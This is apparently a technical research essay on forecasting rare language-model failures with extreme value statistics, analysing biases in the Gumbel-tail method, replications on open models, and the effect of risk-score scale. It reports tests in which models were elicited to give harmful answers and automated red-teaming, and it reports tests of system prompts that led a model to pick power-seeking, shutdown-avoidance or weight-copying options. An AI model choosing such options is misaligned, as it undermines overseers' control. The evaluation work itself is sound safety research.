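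The errors at N = 90,000 are surprisingly low. At N = 50,000 and above, 100,000 queries provide at most one evaluation and deployment pair per topic and model, so the average errors there come from far fewer forecasts than those at N = 10,000. Some topics may also have had too few queries left after filtering for the largest test, which would make the columns hard to compare.

The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The higher figure in Anthropic's summary, 86%, covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the misses must have been very large. Even if every successful forecast was off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% would need an average error of 3.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,500, to produce that average.

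Most of these errors are in very small probabilities. On the ordinary probability scale, the average errors were all below 0.02, but that is little help to an evaluator who wants to know whether a one-in-a-billion response will become a one-in-a-million one.

The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases for the Gumbel-tail method and 72% for the baseline, and the baseline's underestimates were usually larger. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as the rate for an unbiased method. But the Gumbel-tail method forecasts the score that one query in N exceeds, and the worst of N random queries exceeds that score about 63% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 0.63. Even with exact knowledge of the tail, forecasts made this way would therefore be too low in about 63% of cases. Measured against 63% instead of 50%, the Gumbel-tail forecasts lean further towards overestimation.

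For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues switched to the probability of the key term given the preceding words of the harmful answer, which is usually much higher than the probability of the whole answer. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each topic, used values of τ from 10% to 90%, and made a forecast only when fewer than one in m queries exceeded τ. The average error fell from 0.84 with 100 test queries to 0.76 with 1,000, while the baseline's rose from 3.31 to 4.04. A modest error in the top scores can cause a huge error in the forecast frequency because the survival probability falls very steeply far out in a normal tail.

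Averaging the logarithms of the forecasts from many evaluation sets roughly halved the Gumbel-tail error, to 0.38, but barely reduced the baseline's error. Much of the Gumbel-tail error therefore came from which test queries happened to be sampled, and a developer with only one evaluation set cannot reduce it this way.

The aggregate-risk tests used up to N = 500,000 deployment queries, drawn with replacement from the original 100,000. With m = 1,000, the average error was 1.3 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.5 for the baseline. The Gumbel-tail error grew from 1.14 at N = 10,000 to 1.36 at N = 500,000. The largest test deployments are easier to forecast than real ones because they reuse queries and so contain none rarer than the rarest of the original 100,000.

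### Sampling whole answers

Users can receive the same information in many forms, so a fixed answer is a convenient but incomplete stand-in for harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they counted the outputs that contained the key term. For each topic, they used 10,000 queries and sampled 100 outputs per query, or 500 if few queries had produced any such outputs. They left out topics where an initial sample had already found a query with an elicitation probability above 50%.

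Plots of these elicitation probabilities were often close to the expected straight line, though not for every topic. The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest elicitation probability in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about three. When the worst query's elicitation probability was below 50% in testing and above 50% in deployment, the Gumbel-tail method predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

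This test was easier than the earlier one, so its error of 0.17 is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.7. With 100 outputs per query, non-zero estimates can only range from 1% to 100%, or two orders of magnitude, while fixed answers can have probabilities many orders of magnitude lower. The log-normal baseline could not be used in this test because too many queries had an estimated probability of zero.

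The presence of a key term is also only a proxy for useful instructions, since an output can contain the term without answering the question. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, although importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later applied to harmful outputs, can reduce the amount needed.

### Tests on misaligned choices

The other main experiment involved ordinary instructions instead of attempts at misuse. A developer building a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, which tells the model what role to play. Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast whether some unusual system prompt would lead the model to choose actions the developer did not want.

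Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, with varying tones and levels of detail. It also wrote multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option: 41 on seeking power, 33 on avoiding shutdown and 33 on copying the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. The same model then answered the questions. For a given question, each system prompt counted as a query, and the query's elicitation probability was the probability that the model picked the misaligned option.

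| Forecast | Measure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, all questions | Error in probability | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Worst prompt, no test prompt above 50% | Error in probability | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Worst prompt, no test prompt above 50% | Error in base-10 logarithm | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Share of prompts above 50% | Error in base-10 logarithm | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to a release decision. If a test prompt already makes the model choose the misaligned option more often than not, the developer doesn't need a forecast to find the problem. The Gumbel-tail method still did better on the harder questions, but by a smaller margin. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one score per prompt, the two methods had similar errors.

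All the questions were synthetic and had only two options. Jones and colleagues note that a model might behave differently when it has to act on an open-ended request than when it picks an option.

### Longer forecasts and their limits

Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so for longer forecasts. The misaligned-choice results show a similar pattern: 35% of forecasts for individual questions were too low with 1,000 test prompts and 10,000 deployment prompts (R = 10), compared with 17% with 100 test prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts (R = 900). One likely cause is the rank term, which is present even when the tail is perfectly straight.

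They reported the overestimation in an experiment on automated red-teaming, where one model writes queries to attack another. With a fixed budget, a red team could buy many queries from the cheap Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer from the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 223 combinations of test size, budget and price, the forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often better. When the two models' true worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

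In one example from that experiment, the worst-query risk rose faster with Sonnet's queries than with Haiku's, although both sets targeted the same answer. The slope of the line therefore depends on the model that writes the queries as well as the model that answers them. Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) makes the related point that the power law may reflect differences among the prompts in a dataset more than the distribution of a model's outputs.

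This is a problem if real users' queries differ from those in the test, a case that Jones and colleagues did not study. They suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

Their deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require generating them. They expect the method to extend to such scales, but their description of this as "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot understates the distance. A forecast from 100 queries to 90,000 extends the line by the natural log of 900, or 6.8. Going from 1,000 queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic in 2025 extends it by 14.7, more than twice as far, and the effect of any error in the slope grows in proportion to that distance.

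With ten scores, the slope is uncertain even if every assumption holds. Its standard error is at least about 32% of the slope, which is the figure for a maximum-likelihood fit to an exponential tail. In the example with a forecast of 1.1% for 100,000 queries, changing σ by that amount while keeping the line through the centre of the ten points moves the forecast to about 0.1% or 5%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to the evaluation set and recommend adding uncertainty estimates. They also suggest testing how well each of the three extreme-value distributions fits, but ten scores would rarely be enough to distinguish them.

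### Later tests on other models

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, using 30% of them (the evaluation set) to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70% (the deployment set). The predictions were accurate, but they came directly from the observed distribution, with no fitted line. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the test provides little evidence about long extrapolations.

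Schwarzer and Niekum came closer to a replication. They took 85,601 real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. This replaced the test on dangerous information, which would have required releasing material that others could misuse. They applied the Gumbel-tail method to eleven openly available models, six from the Qwen3 family and five from Gemma 3, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each combination of test size and deployment size, they repeated the forecast on 200 random draws.

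With 44 test prompts, the median forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where the forecast underestimated each model's risk most, the actual worst-query risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This error did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. It was a factor of 55 for the smallest Gemma model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

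These figures come from the least favourable deployment size for each model, so they overstate the typical error. The test sets were also less than half the size of the smallest ones Jones and colleagues used. The tail was defined very broadly, as the top ten of 44 scores, which is almost a quarter of the sample. The direction of the error still matters, because the forecasts were usually too high on queries that a language model had written to a template but could be far too low on these real prompts.

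## Whether the same bias appears in AI failure forecasts

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026) derives a formula for the Gumbel-tail method's error that allows for both overestimates and underestimates. Part of the error arises because the method draws a straight line where the tail bends, and this part is closely related to second-order bias. Another part remains even when the tail is straight.

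### Splitting the forecast error

The tail-quantile curve q(y) gives the score at depth y, where y is minus the log of the share of queries that score higher. The highest of m test scores lies near depth log m, and the i-th highest lies near log m − log i. The Gumbel-tail method treats these typical depths as exact. It fits a line through the top k scores and extends the line to estimate the score at depth log N = log m + r, where r = log R.

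The true depths are random. Write the depth of the i-th highest test score as log m + T_i, where T_i varies around −log i, and the depth of the worst deployment query as log N + W. Near log m, a Taylor expansion gives

q(log m + t) ≈ q + q′t + ½q″t²,

where q and its derivatives on the right are all taken at log m. If the curve is straight (q″ = 0), every top score equals q + q′T_i. The line-fitting method responds simply to such changes: adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the forecast, and multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the forecast by it. The forecast is therefore q + q′F, where F is the forecast that the method would make from the T_i alone. The worst deployment score is q + q′(r + W), so the error is q′(F − r − W).

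If the curve bends, each T_i effectively moves by a small multiple of T_i². Let G be the rate at which F changes when the T_i move in those proportions. The full expansion is then

forecast − worst deployment score = q′[F − (r + W)] + ½q″[G − (r + W)²] + remainder.

The first part is the rank term and the second is the curvature term. The remainder is small if q″ and the third derivative are small compared with q′ over the whole range from the fitted scores to the deployment depth. This condition is harder to meet for longer forecasts.

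The proof also assumes that the test and deployment queries are independent draws from one distribution and that no two of the top scores are equal. Estimating the scores by repeated sampling can violate the last assumption. With 100 outputs per query, every estimated elicitation probability is a whole-number percentage, so ties among the top ten are likely.

Statisticians had studied part of this problem before anyone studied it in language models. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* describes the extrapolation error of standard extreme-quantile estimators as the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion. Here, that remainder would be ½q″r² to leading order. Schwarzer and Niekum's formula also accounts for the randomness that comes from fitting a line to only a few scores.

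### An error that a straight tail does not remove

In large samples, the distribution of F − r − W depends only on k and R. For k = 10, Schwarzer and Niekum calculated its average, which is the average rank term in units of q′. They also calculated the average gap between the forecast and the one-in-N score. The last column of the table shows the effect of the bias measured against the worst query when q′ = 0.3 and the worst deployment query's true elicitation probability is one in 10,000.

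| R | Average error against the worst of N queries | Average error against the one-in-N score | Forecast when the truth is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.859 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.574 | 1.151 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 1.371 | 7 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1.526 | 2.103 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.258 | 2.835 | 9 in 1,000 |

With R = 100 and a true probability of one in 10,000, the elicitation score is −log(9.21) = −2.22. The average bias of 1.526 × 0.3 = 0.46 raises the score to −1.76, which converts back to a probability of exp(−exp(1.76)), or about 3 in 1,000. This is 30 times the true probability. The same shift matters much less for a query that is already dangerous, since it would raise a true probability of 50% only to about 65%.

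The two columns of errors differ by 0.577 because the worst of N queries scores, on average, 0.577 units of q′ above the one-in-N score. The worst score also varies between deployments, with a standard deviation of 1.28 units, and no forecaster can predict this variation.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked the table by applying the method to exponential scores, whose tail-quantile curve is exactly straight. They ran a million trials of 10,000 test scores each for every R, and the average errors agreed with the theory to within about 0.005.

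The bias is positive mainly because the highest scores are usually further apart than the method assumes. In an exponential tail, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores averages one unit of q′, but the method assumes log 2, or 0.69. The next gap averages 0.50, but the method assumes 0.41. The fitted line therefore makes the score rise too quickly with depth. The method also regresses log survival on the score and then inverts the line. Random variation in the scores flattens the line before it is inverted, which makes the score rise even faster with depth.

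Together, these effects make the fitted scale, −1/a, too large by 32% on average when k = 10. About two-thirds of the excess comes from the assumed depths. In the table, the error against the worst query follows the formula 0.06 + 0.318 log R, so each tenfold increase in R adds 0.73 units of q′. For a test of 1,000 queries and one day of ChatGPT traffic in 2025, the average bias would be 4.7 units.

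Calculating the survival probabilities with Hazen's formula, (i − 0.5)/m, instead of i/(m + 1) would remove much of this bias, because it moves the top score much more than the tenth. Using i/m makes almost no difference, because it moves every point by the same tiny amount. A rough calculation for an exponential tail suggests that Hazen's formula would reduce the average error in the scale from 32% to about 5%, a large improvement for a long forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum, however, expect the choice of formula to have little effect on the forecast.

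An evaluator who keeps the original formula could instead subtract the average bias. To find it, they would divide the fitted scale by 1.318 to estimate q′, then multiply the result by the figure in the table. In the earlier example with a = −4.605, m = 1,000 and N = 100,000, this lowers the forecast for the worst query from 1.1% to 0.3%. The correction is right on average only if the tail is straight. If the tail thickens further out, the original forecast may already be too low, and subtracting the rank bias would then increase the error.

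### Whether the rank term explains the published errors

The rank term predicts that overestimates grow with the length of the forecast, as Jones and colleagues reported. It also helps explain why so few of their forecasts of worst-query risk were too low.

A tail that thins out further along would also produce overestimates that grow with distance, so this agreement does not show that their tails were straight. Holding R fixed while increasing the number of test queries could separate the two explanations. In units of q′, the average rank term would stay the same, while second-order bias should shrink as the fitted scores move deeper into the tail.

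Some of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. At R = 100, the average error in the base-10 logarithm was 2.15 with 100 test queries, 1.84 with 200 and 1.71 with 500. With 1,000 test queries and R = 90, it was 1.21. This decline looks like fading second-order bias, but much of it could come from the choice of units. A fixed error in the elicitation score changes log p by an amount proportional to log p, which is closer to zero for the worst query in a larger deployment because that query's probability is higher. If q′ is 0.3, going from 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries roughly halves −log p for the worst query, which alone would reduce an error of 2.15 to about 1.1. A clearer test would measure errors in the elicitation score and divide them by an estimate of q′.

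The rank term is a poor explanation for the underestimates on real toxic prompts, because with k = 10 its average is positive for every R in the table. A consistent underestimate must come from something else, such as a thickening tail or a dangerous kind of prompt missing from the test sample. Chance can still make an individual forecast too low, especially with only 44 test prompts.

### Curvature in the language of extreme value theory

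The ratio q″/q′ is the local shape described earlier, the value of ξ that a GPD would need to match the tail at a given depth. It also exactly links Schwarzer and Niekum's curvature term to the second-order function A from extreme value theory.

Let U(t) be the one-in-t score, so that q(y) = U(e^y). Differentiating twice and writing t for e^y gives

q′(y) = tU′(t) and q″(y) = tU′(t) + t²U″(t).

Dividing the second by the first gives q″/q′ = 1 + tU″(t)/U′(t). Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the standard choice of A for a smooth tail, here with U in place of their b:

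A(t) = tU″(t)/U′(t) − ξ + 1.

Comparing the two expressions shows that

q″(y)/q′(y) = ξ + A(e^y).

This identity connects AI failure forecasting to extreme value statistics. The quantity that makes a forecast of language-model failures curve is the sum of the limiting shape and the second-order function that statisticians use to describe slow convergence.

The identity also agrees with the usual definition of A as a limit. The ratio q″/q′ is the rate of change of log q′, so integrating ξ + A gives the change in log q′ between two depths. Further into the tail, A(ts) is approximately A(t)s^ρ. Using this approximation and integrating once more gives

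U(ts) − U(t) ≈ q′(log t) × [(s^ξ − 1)/ξ + A(t)H(s)],

where H(s) is the integral of x^(ξ−1)(x^ρ − 1)/ρ from 1 to s. The first term in the brackets is the GPD, and the second is the departure that the second-order condition describes.

The Gumbel-tail method assumes a local shape of zero, which can cause two errors. If ξ is not zero, the assumed limiting shape is wrong, and the error remains however many queries the evaluator tests. If ξ is zero but A is not, the limiting shape is right but the tail has not yet converged to it, which is second-order bias in the strict sense. The curvature term combines the two errors.

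The next table gives the local shape for six kinds of tail. Where ξ is zero, the whole of the local shape is A.

| Distribution of scores | Limiting shape ξ | Local shape at one in 1,000 | Local shape at one in a million | Effect of bending on a straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1 | −1 | −1 | too high |
| Normal | 0 | −0.082 | −0.039 | too high |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.004 | slightly too high |
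| Exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Log-normal | 0 | 0.215 | 0.163 | too low |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | too low |

The log-normal row refers to log-normal risk scores. The log-normal baseline of Jones and colleagues corresponds to the normal row.

The last two rows are almost identical at the one-in-1,000 score, but their errors have different causes. The log-normal error is entirely second-order bias, because that tail eventually straightens. The Pareto error comes entirely from setting ξ to zero for a tail that never straightens, and fitting a GPD with ξ = 0.2 would remove it. The same fit to the log-normal tail would be close near the data but would eventually overstate the risk, because the local shape falls towards zero. Ten scores are too few to establish even that the local shape is positive.

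A ξ of zero therefore does not by itself justify a straight line. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* shows that distributions with a Gumbel limit fall into three groups, according to the conditions under which an exponential-tail estimator's error vanishes. For some of these distributions, the Weissman estimator, which assumes a heavy tail, can have a smaller extrapolation error than the exponential one. This is possible with a log-normal tail, for example, because over a limited range it resembles a heavy tail more than an exponential one.

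An evaluator who could estimate A would in principle know how far the local shape is from its limit. Belzile and Davison describe second-order functions such as A as extremely difficult to estimate and doubt that they can be used in data analysis. The corrections described earlier do estimate second-order parameters, but they typically use hundreds of high scores, and their results can depend heavily on the value of ρ.

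### The hazard-rate rule

As we saw earlier, a straight-line forecast is too high if the hazard rate rises with the score and too low if it falls. The reason is that the hazard rate h(x) is the slope of depth plotted against score. Since q is the inverse of that function,

q′ = 1/h and q″ = −h′/h³.

A rising hazard rate therefore makes q″ negative, and a constant one gives an exponential tail with no curvature term.

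If a score has a maximum, its hazard rate rises near that maximum because the remaining queries have less room above them. Combining several kinds of query can instead make the hazard rate fall. Suppose the scores of ordinary and adversarial queries both have exponential tails, and the adversarial tail has the larger scale. As the score rises, ordinary queries drop out faster, so adversarial queries make up a growing share of those that remain. The hazard rate therefore falls, and a line fitted where ordinary queries are still common underestimates the risk.

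The rule describes the tail only near log m, where the expansion is centred, so it does not account for a bend that begins further out. If a score has a ceiling well beyond the test data, q″ at log m may be close to zero even though the forecast exceeds the ceiling. The resulting error is in the remainder term.

The remainder can be as large as the other terms. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated all three terms for several standard distributions, using 5,000 test scores, 50,000 deployment scores and k = 10. For uniform scores between 0 and 1, the rank term averaged 0.79 units of q′, the curvature term was 5.86 and the remainder was 5.65. For a Pareto tail with ξ = 1/3, the remainder was about −0.7. For exponential and log-normal scores, it was within 0.05 of zero.

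For uniform scores, q′ at the one-in-5,000 score is only 0.0002, so an error of 12 units of q′ is about 0.0024 in the score. The average forecast would be about 1.002, although no score can exceed 1. Units of q′ are useful for comparing sources of error within one forecast, but to judge whether the error matters, an evaluator has to convert it back into the risk score or a probability.

### Using more than ten scores

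Fitting the line to more scores reduces the noise in its slope. For a maximum likelihood fit to an exponential tail, using 100 scores instead of ten cuts the standard error of the scale by about two-thirds. Using more scores also reduces the average rank term. On exponential scores with R = 10, the average error against the worst query falls from 0.79 units of q′ at k = 10 to about zero near k = 100, then becomes negative because a precise fit forecasts the one-in-N score, which is 0.577 units below the average worst score.

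However, using more of the top scores means the line has to fit a longer stretch of the curve. The top ten scores cover depths from about log m − 2.3 to log m, while the top 100 start at log m − 4.6. If the curve bends, the line then follows the curve's average direction over a region further from the target.

For a gently curved tail, we can approximate the curvature error by placing every score at its typical depth. At R = 10, the curvature term is then about −5.9q″ with ten scores and −13q″ with 100. If the local shape is −0.11, the extra curvature error from using 100 scores instead of ten is about 0.8q′, which cancels the reduction in the rank term. If the tail bends more sharply than that, using 100 scores makes the forecast less noisy but increases the average overestimate.

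Schwarzer and Niekum therefore expect the error to fall and then rise as k increases when the tail is curved. Choosing k for a Hill estimate involves a similar compromise between variance and second-order bias. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest increasing k to diagnose forecast errors. If forecasts improve, the main problem is probably rank noise, and if they get worse, it is probably the shape of the tail. Two scores they computed on real conversations behaved differently as k increased, so one value of k is unlikely to suit every risk score.

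The diagnostic requires deployment data or a large held-out sample to measure the error. With one small test set, an evaluator can only see whether the forecast changes with k. A change may reflect curvature or noise.

### Which error is larger

The rank term grows with log R and the curvature term grows roughly with (log R)², so curvature matters more in longer forecasts. At R = 100, a local shape of roughly 0.1 is enough for the curvature term to cancel the average rank term. A slightly heavy tail can therefore cause overestimates in short forecasts and underestimates in long ones.

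The next table compares the average rank term with the error from bending for normal and log-normal scores, with 1,000 test queries and k = 10. The last two columns show how the fitted line compares with the true one-in-N score when each test score is at its typical depth, so they include the remainder as well as the curvature term. Everything is in units of q′.

| R | Average rank term | Bending, normal scores | Bending, log-normal scores |
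|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.8 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| 100 | +1.5 | +1.3 | −4.0 |
| 1,000 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −9.1 |
| 2.5 million | +4.7 | +6.3 | −57 |

For normal scores, both errors raise the forecast. The rank error is larger at R = 10, the two are almost equal at R = 1,000, and the bending error is larger for a forecast of a day's ChatGPT traffic. For log-normal scores, the bending error is larger at every length in the table, and the forecast is too low on average. Adding the columns gives only an approximate total because the rank averages assume a straight tail.

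The published tests therefore also give only limited evidence about much longer forecasts. If the elicitation scores had a normal tail, the average overestimate at R = 1,000 would be about 4.5 units of q′, and the rank term would account for half of it. Subtracting the rank bias would leave an error of 2.2 units, which might seem acceptable, but the same correction at R = 2.5 million would leave 6.3 units.

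Second-order bias therefore also affects forecasts of AI failures, but removing it would not make the Gumbel-tail method unbiased. For a gamma tail with shape 2, bending contributes only about 0.2 units at R = 100, compared with 1.5 from the rank term, so most of the average error comes from how the method fits its line. Even with both terms corrected, the forecast can be far too low if the test sample contains no example of a failure mode that appears in deployment.

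## How the risk score changes the apparent tail

The bend in a tail depends partly on the scale the evaluator uses to measure risk. The evaluator can record a query's risk as an elicitation probability, the logarithm of that probability or an elicitation score. These scales put the queries in the same order but space them differently, and the spacing determines how a fitted curve extends beyond the data. The shape ξ and the second-order parameter ρ therefore describe a model's scores on one scale, and a nonlinear change of scale can alter both.

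### Four forecasts from one test

In the earlier example of the Gumbel-tail method, the one-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 5 in a million, and a straight line through the elicitation scores gave a forecast of 1.1% for the one-in-100,000 query. Suppose the evaluator draws the straight line on another scale, matching the height and slope of the original line at the one-in-1,000 query. One such scale is the logit, or log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

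| Scale on which the line is straight | Forecast for the one-in-100,000 query |
|---|---|
| Probability, p | 7 in 100,000 |
| Elicitation score, −log(−log p) | 1.1% |
| Logit, log(p/(1 − p)) | 50% |
| Log probability, log p | 100% |

The model and its test results are the same in every row, so the assumption of an exponential tail is not definite until the evaluator specifies the risk score.

A short calculation gives the general rule. Suppose the evaluator replaces each score x with g(x), where g is a smooth increasing function. The new tail-quantile curve is g(q(y)), and differentiating it twice gives

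new local shape = q″/q′ + q′ × g″/g′,

where g′ and g″ are the derivatives of g at x = q(y). The first term is the old local shape. A simple change of units, such as doubling every score, has g″ = 0 and leaves the shape alone. If g curves upwards, the tail looks heavier on the new scale, and if g curves downwards, it looks lighter. In the example, the elicitation score has a local shape of zero, but at the one-in-1,000 query the local shape is −0.22 for log p and +2.4 for p.

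The choice of scale also affects how fast a tail converges to its limiting shape. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) introduces the problem with two analysts who each measure the largest disk in 100 boxes. One fits an extreme value distribution to the radii, while the other fits one to the areas and converts the answer. Converting radius to area involves squaring, which doubles ξ for a heavy tail. For normal scores, squaring leaves the limiting shape at zero but makes the tail approach it much faster. Squaring changes the local shape from −0.082 to +0.014 at the one-in-1,000 score, and from −0.039 to +0.003 at the one-in-a-million score. The straight line that overstated a one-in-a-billion rate by a factor of 56 would understate it by a factor of only 1.8 if the evaluator squared the scores first.

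Squaring the scores corrects the bias here without adding noise, but only because we know that the scores are normal. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (2010) covers the case where the right power is unknown. It applies the extreme value model to (x^λ − 1)/λ, or to log x when λ = 0, and treats λ as a fourth parameter. Estimating λ from the same few high scores increases the variance of the evaluator's estimate, as the other corrections for second-order bias do.

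### A probability and its logit

Many risk scores are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose that the logit of such a score has an exactly exponential tail with scale σ. The general rule then gives the probability a local shape of σ(1 − 2p). For σ = 1, the two scales compare as follows:

| Probability | Local shape of the logit | Local shape of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | +0.98 |
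| 10% | 0 | +0.80 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | −0.80 |
| 99% | 0 | −0.98 |

A GPD fitted to probabilities around 1% would have a tail so heavy that its mean is barely finite, although no probability can exceed 1. The limiting shape ξ is −σ, or −1 here. The second-order function A, which is the local shape minus the limiting one, equals 2σ(1 − p). It shrinks like t^(−σ), so ρ = −σ. On the logit scale, A is zero at every depth. Switching from the logit to the probability therefore changes ξ from 0 to −1 and introduces a large second-order bias.

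A second problem arises when a score saturates, meaning that many different outputs receive nearly the maximum score. Zhou shows that if a fixed share of scores sits exactly at the maximum, the fitted ξ approaches −1 as the threshold rises towards it. A GPD with ξ = −1 is uniform between the threshold and an upper limit. An evaluator can learn from such a fit where the scoring scale ends, but not how harmful the highest-scoring outputs are.

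### Probabilities estimated from a few outputs

For most harms, an evaluator has to estimate elicitation probabilities by sampling outputs and counting the harmful ones. If none of a query's sampled outputs are harmful, its estimated probability is zero and its elicitation score is minus infinity. Fitting a line to ten scores requires all ten to be finite, which may be why Jones and colleagues increased the number of outputs from 100 to 500 for topics where fewer than ten queries had an estimate above zero.

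Estimates from 100 outputs are also whole-number percentages. On the elicitation scale, 1% and 2% are 0.16 apart, and 2% and 3% are 0.11 apart. In the example above, the true gap between the ninth and tenth highest scores averages only about 0.02. Several of the top ten queries will therefore often share the same estimate, leaving the evaluator to fit the line to only a few distinct scores.

Noise matters even more, because the top k queries include some whose risk was overestimated by chance. A query with a true elicitation probability of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 100 samples. When it does, the estimate is at least ten times too high, and that error alone may put the query in the top k.

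Suppose all 1,000 test queries have a true elicitation probability of 1%. If we sample 100 outputs from each, the ten highest-scoring queries will typically be three with five harmful outputs and seven with four. The Gumbel-tail method fits a line to these scores and forecasts a worst-query risk of about 14% for a million queries. The true worst-query risk is still 1%, so the apparent tail is entirely sampling noise.

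Checking the forecast against deployment data would not fully reveal the problem if the evaluator estimates the deployment probabilities the same way. If a million queries each had a true probability of 1%, and the evaluator estimated each from 100 outputs, the highest estimate would usually be 8% or 9%. A forecast of 14% would then seem less than twice as high as it should be, when it is 14 times the true probability. In the repeated-sampling test by Jones and colleagues, both the forecasts and the values used to check them came from such estimates, so the low average error partly reflects how well the method predicts noisy estimates.

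Raising the threshold reduces second-order bias but makes this error worse, because it selects more strongly for unlucky queries. A better remedy is to draw fresh outputs for the top-ranked queries and use only those outputs in the fit, since they played no part in choosing the queries. Jones and colleagues also suggest saving computation by ending sampling early for queries that are unlikely to finish near the top, and the computation saved could be used to draw the fresh outputs. Noise in the risk estimates can also affect the forecasts by Angell and colleagues, which start from an estimated risk for each query.

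### Five gates for a claim about tail shape

Zhou studied how easily these problems can lead to a false conclusion about language models. Zhou tested whether two models with similar average toxicity and similarly bad worst outputs could still differ in ξ, and preregistered the hypotheses, sample size and decision rules before the main runs. Four openly available models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts, and the classifier Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity probability.

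To count as evidence, a pair of models first had to pass five gates:

| Gate | Requirement | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The 95% interval for the difference in mean logit lies within ±0.10 | Treating a more toxic model as one with a different tail shape |
| Tail size | The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the top tenth lies within ±0.20 | Treating a larger tail as a heavier one |
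| Sample size | At least 500 exceedances per model | Treating noise as a difference |
| Fit | An Anderson–Darling test does not reject the GPD at the 5% level | Interpreting ξ when the GPD does not describe the scores |
| Stability | ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles | Relying on one convenient threshold |

The mean and tail-size gates require positive evidence that the models are similar. An ordinary significance test would be a poor substitute, because it can miss a real difference when the sample is small and detect a trivial one when the sample is huge. The Anderson–Darling test measures the gap between the fitted curve and the data, with extra weight at both ends. A pair of models that passed every gate also had to have ξ values more than 0.10 apart, with 95% intervals that did not overlap.

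### What the gates caught

A pilot with 2,000 prompts showed why the sample-size gate is needed. Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models, with a copy whose input representations contained random noise. The estimate of ξ was 0.69 for the original and 0.97 for the noisy copy, a difference of 0.28, and both passed the fit test. But the pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, and the overlapping confidence intervals gave little reason to believe in an effect. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

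The fit gate caught a larger error. On the probability scale, all four models appeared to have very heavy tails, but three of them failed the fit test. Zhou then switched to logits and a higher threshold:

| Model | ξ for probabilities, top 5% | ξ for logits, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

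The heavy-tailed estimates, with ξ near +1, more likely come from the bottom of the probability scale than from its upper limit, which Zhou blames. For Qwen in the pilot, the mean toxicity was 0.003 and the top tenth averaged 0.02. Probability is a poor choice of scale for values this small because it is almost exactly e raised to the logit, so an exponential tail of logits with a scale of about 1 looks like a Pareto tail with ξ of about 1. The upper limit pushes ξ down, so it cannot explain estimates near +1. It does explain the estimate of −1.01 for the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's probabilities, where 14% of the exceedances were above 0.9.

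The negative shape estimates that remain on the logit scale are harder to interpret, because they could equally reflect second-order bias in tails whose limit is exponential or tails that have a finite endpoint. If the logits had a normal tail, whose limiting shape is zero, a GPD fitted to the top 1% would have a shape of about −0.09, based on matching the mean and variance of the exceedances. The four estimates average −0.08, close to this value. But with about 300 exceedances, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.055, which is too large to separate the two explanations.

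A transformation such as the logit can spread out the scores near the ceiling and improve the fit of the GPD, but it cannot restore differences in severity that the classifier failed to record. Detoxify gave a football fan's angry rant a score of 0.9951 and a fictional murder threat 0.9956. On the logit scale, these become 5.3 and 5.4, so the two outputs still appear almost equally severe.

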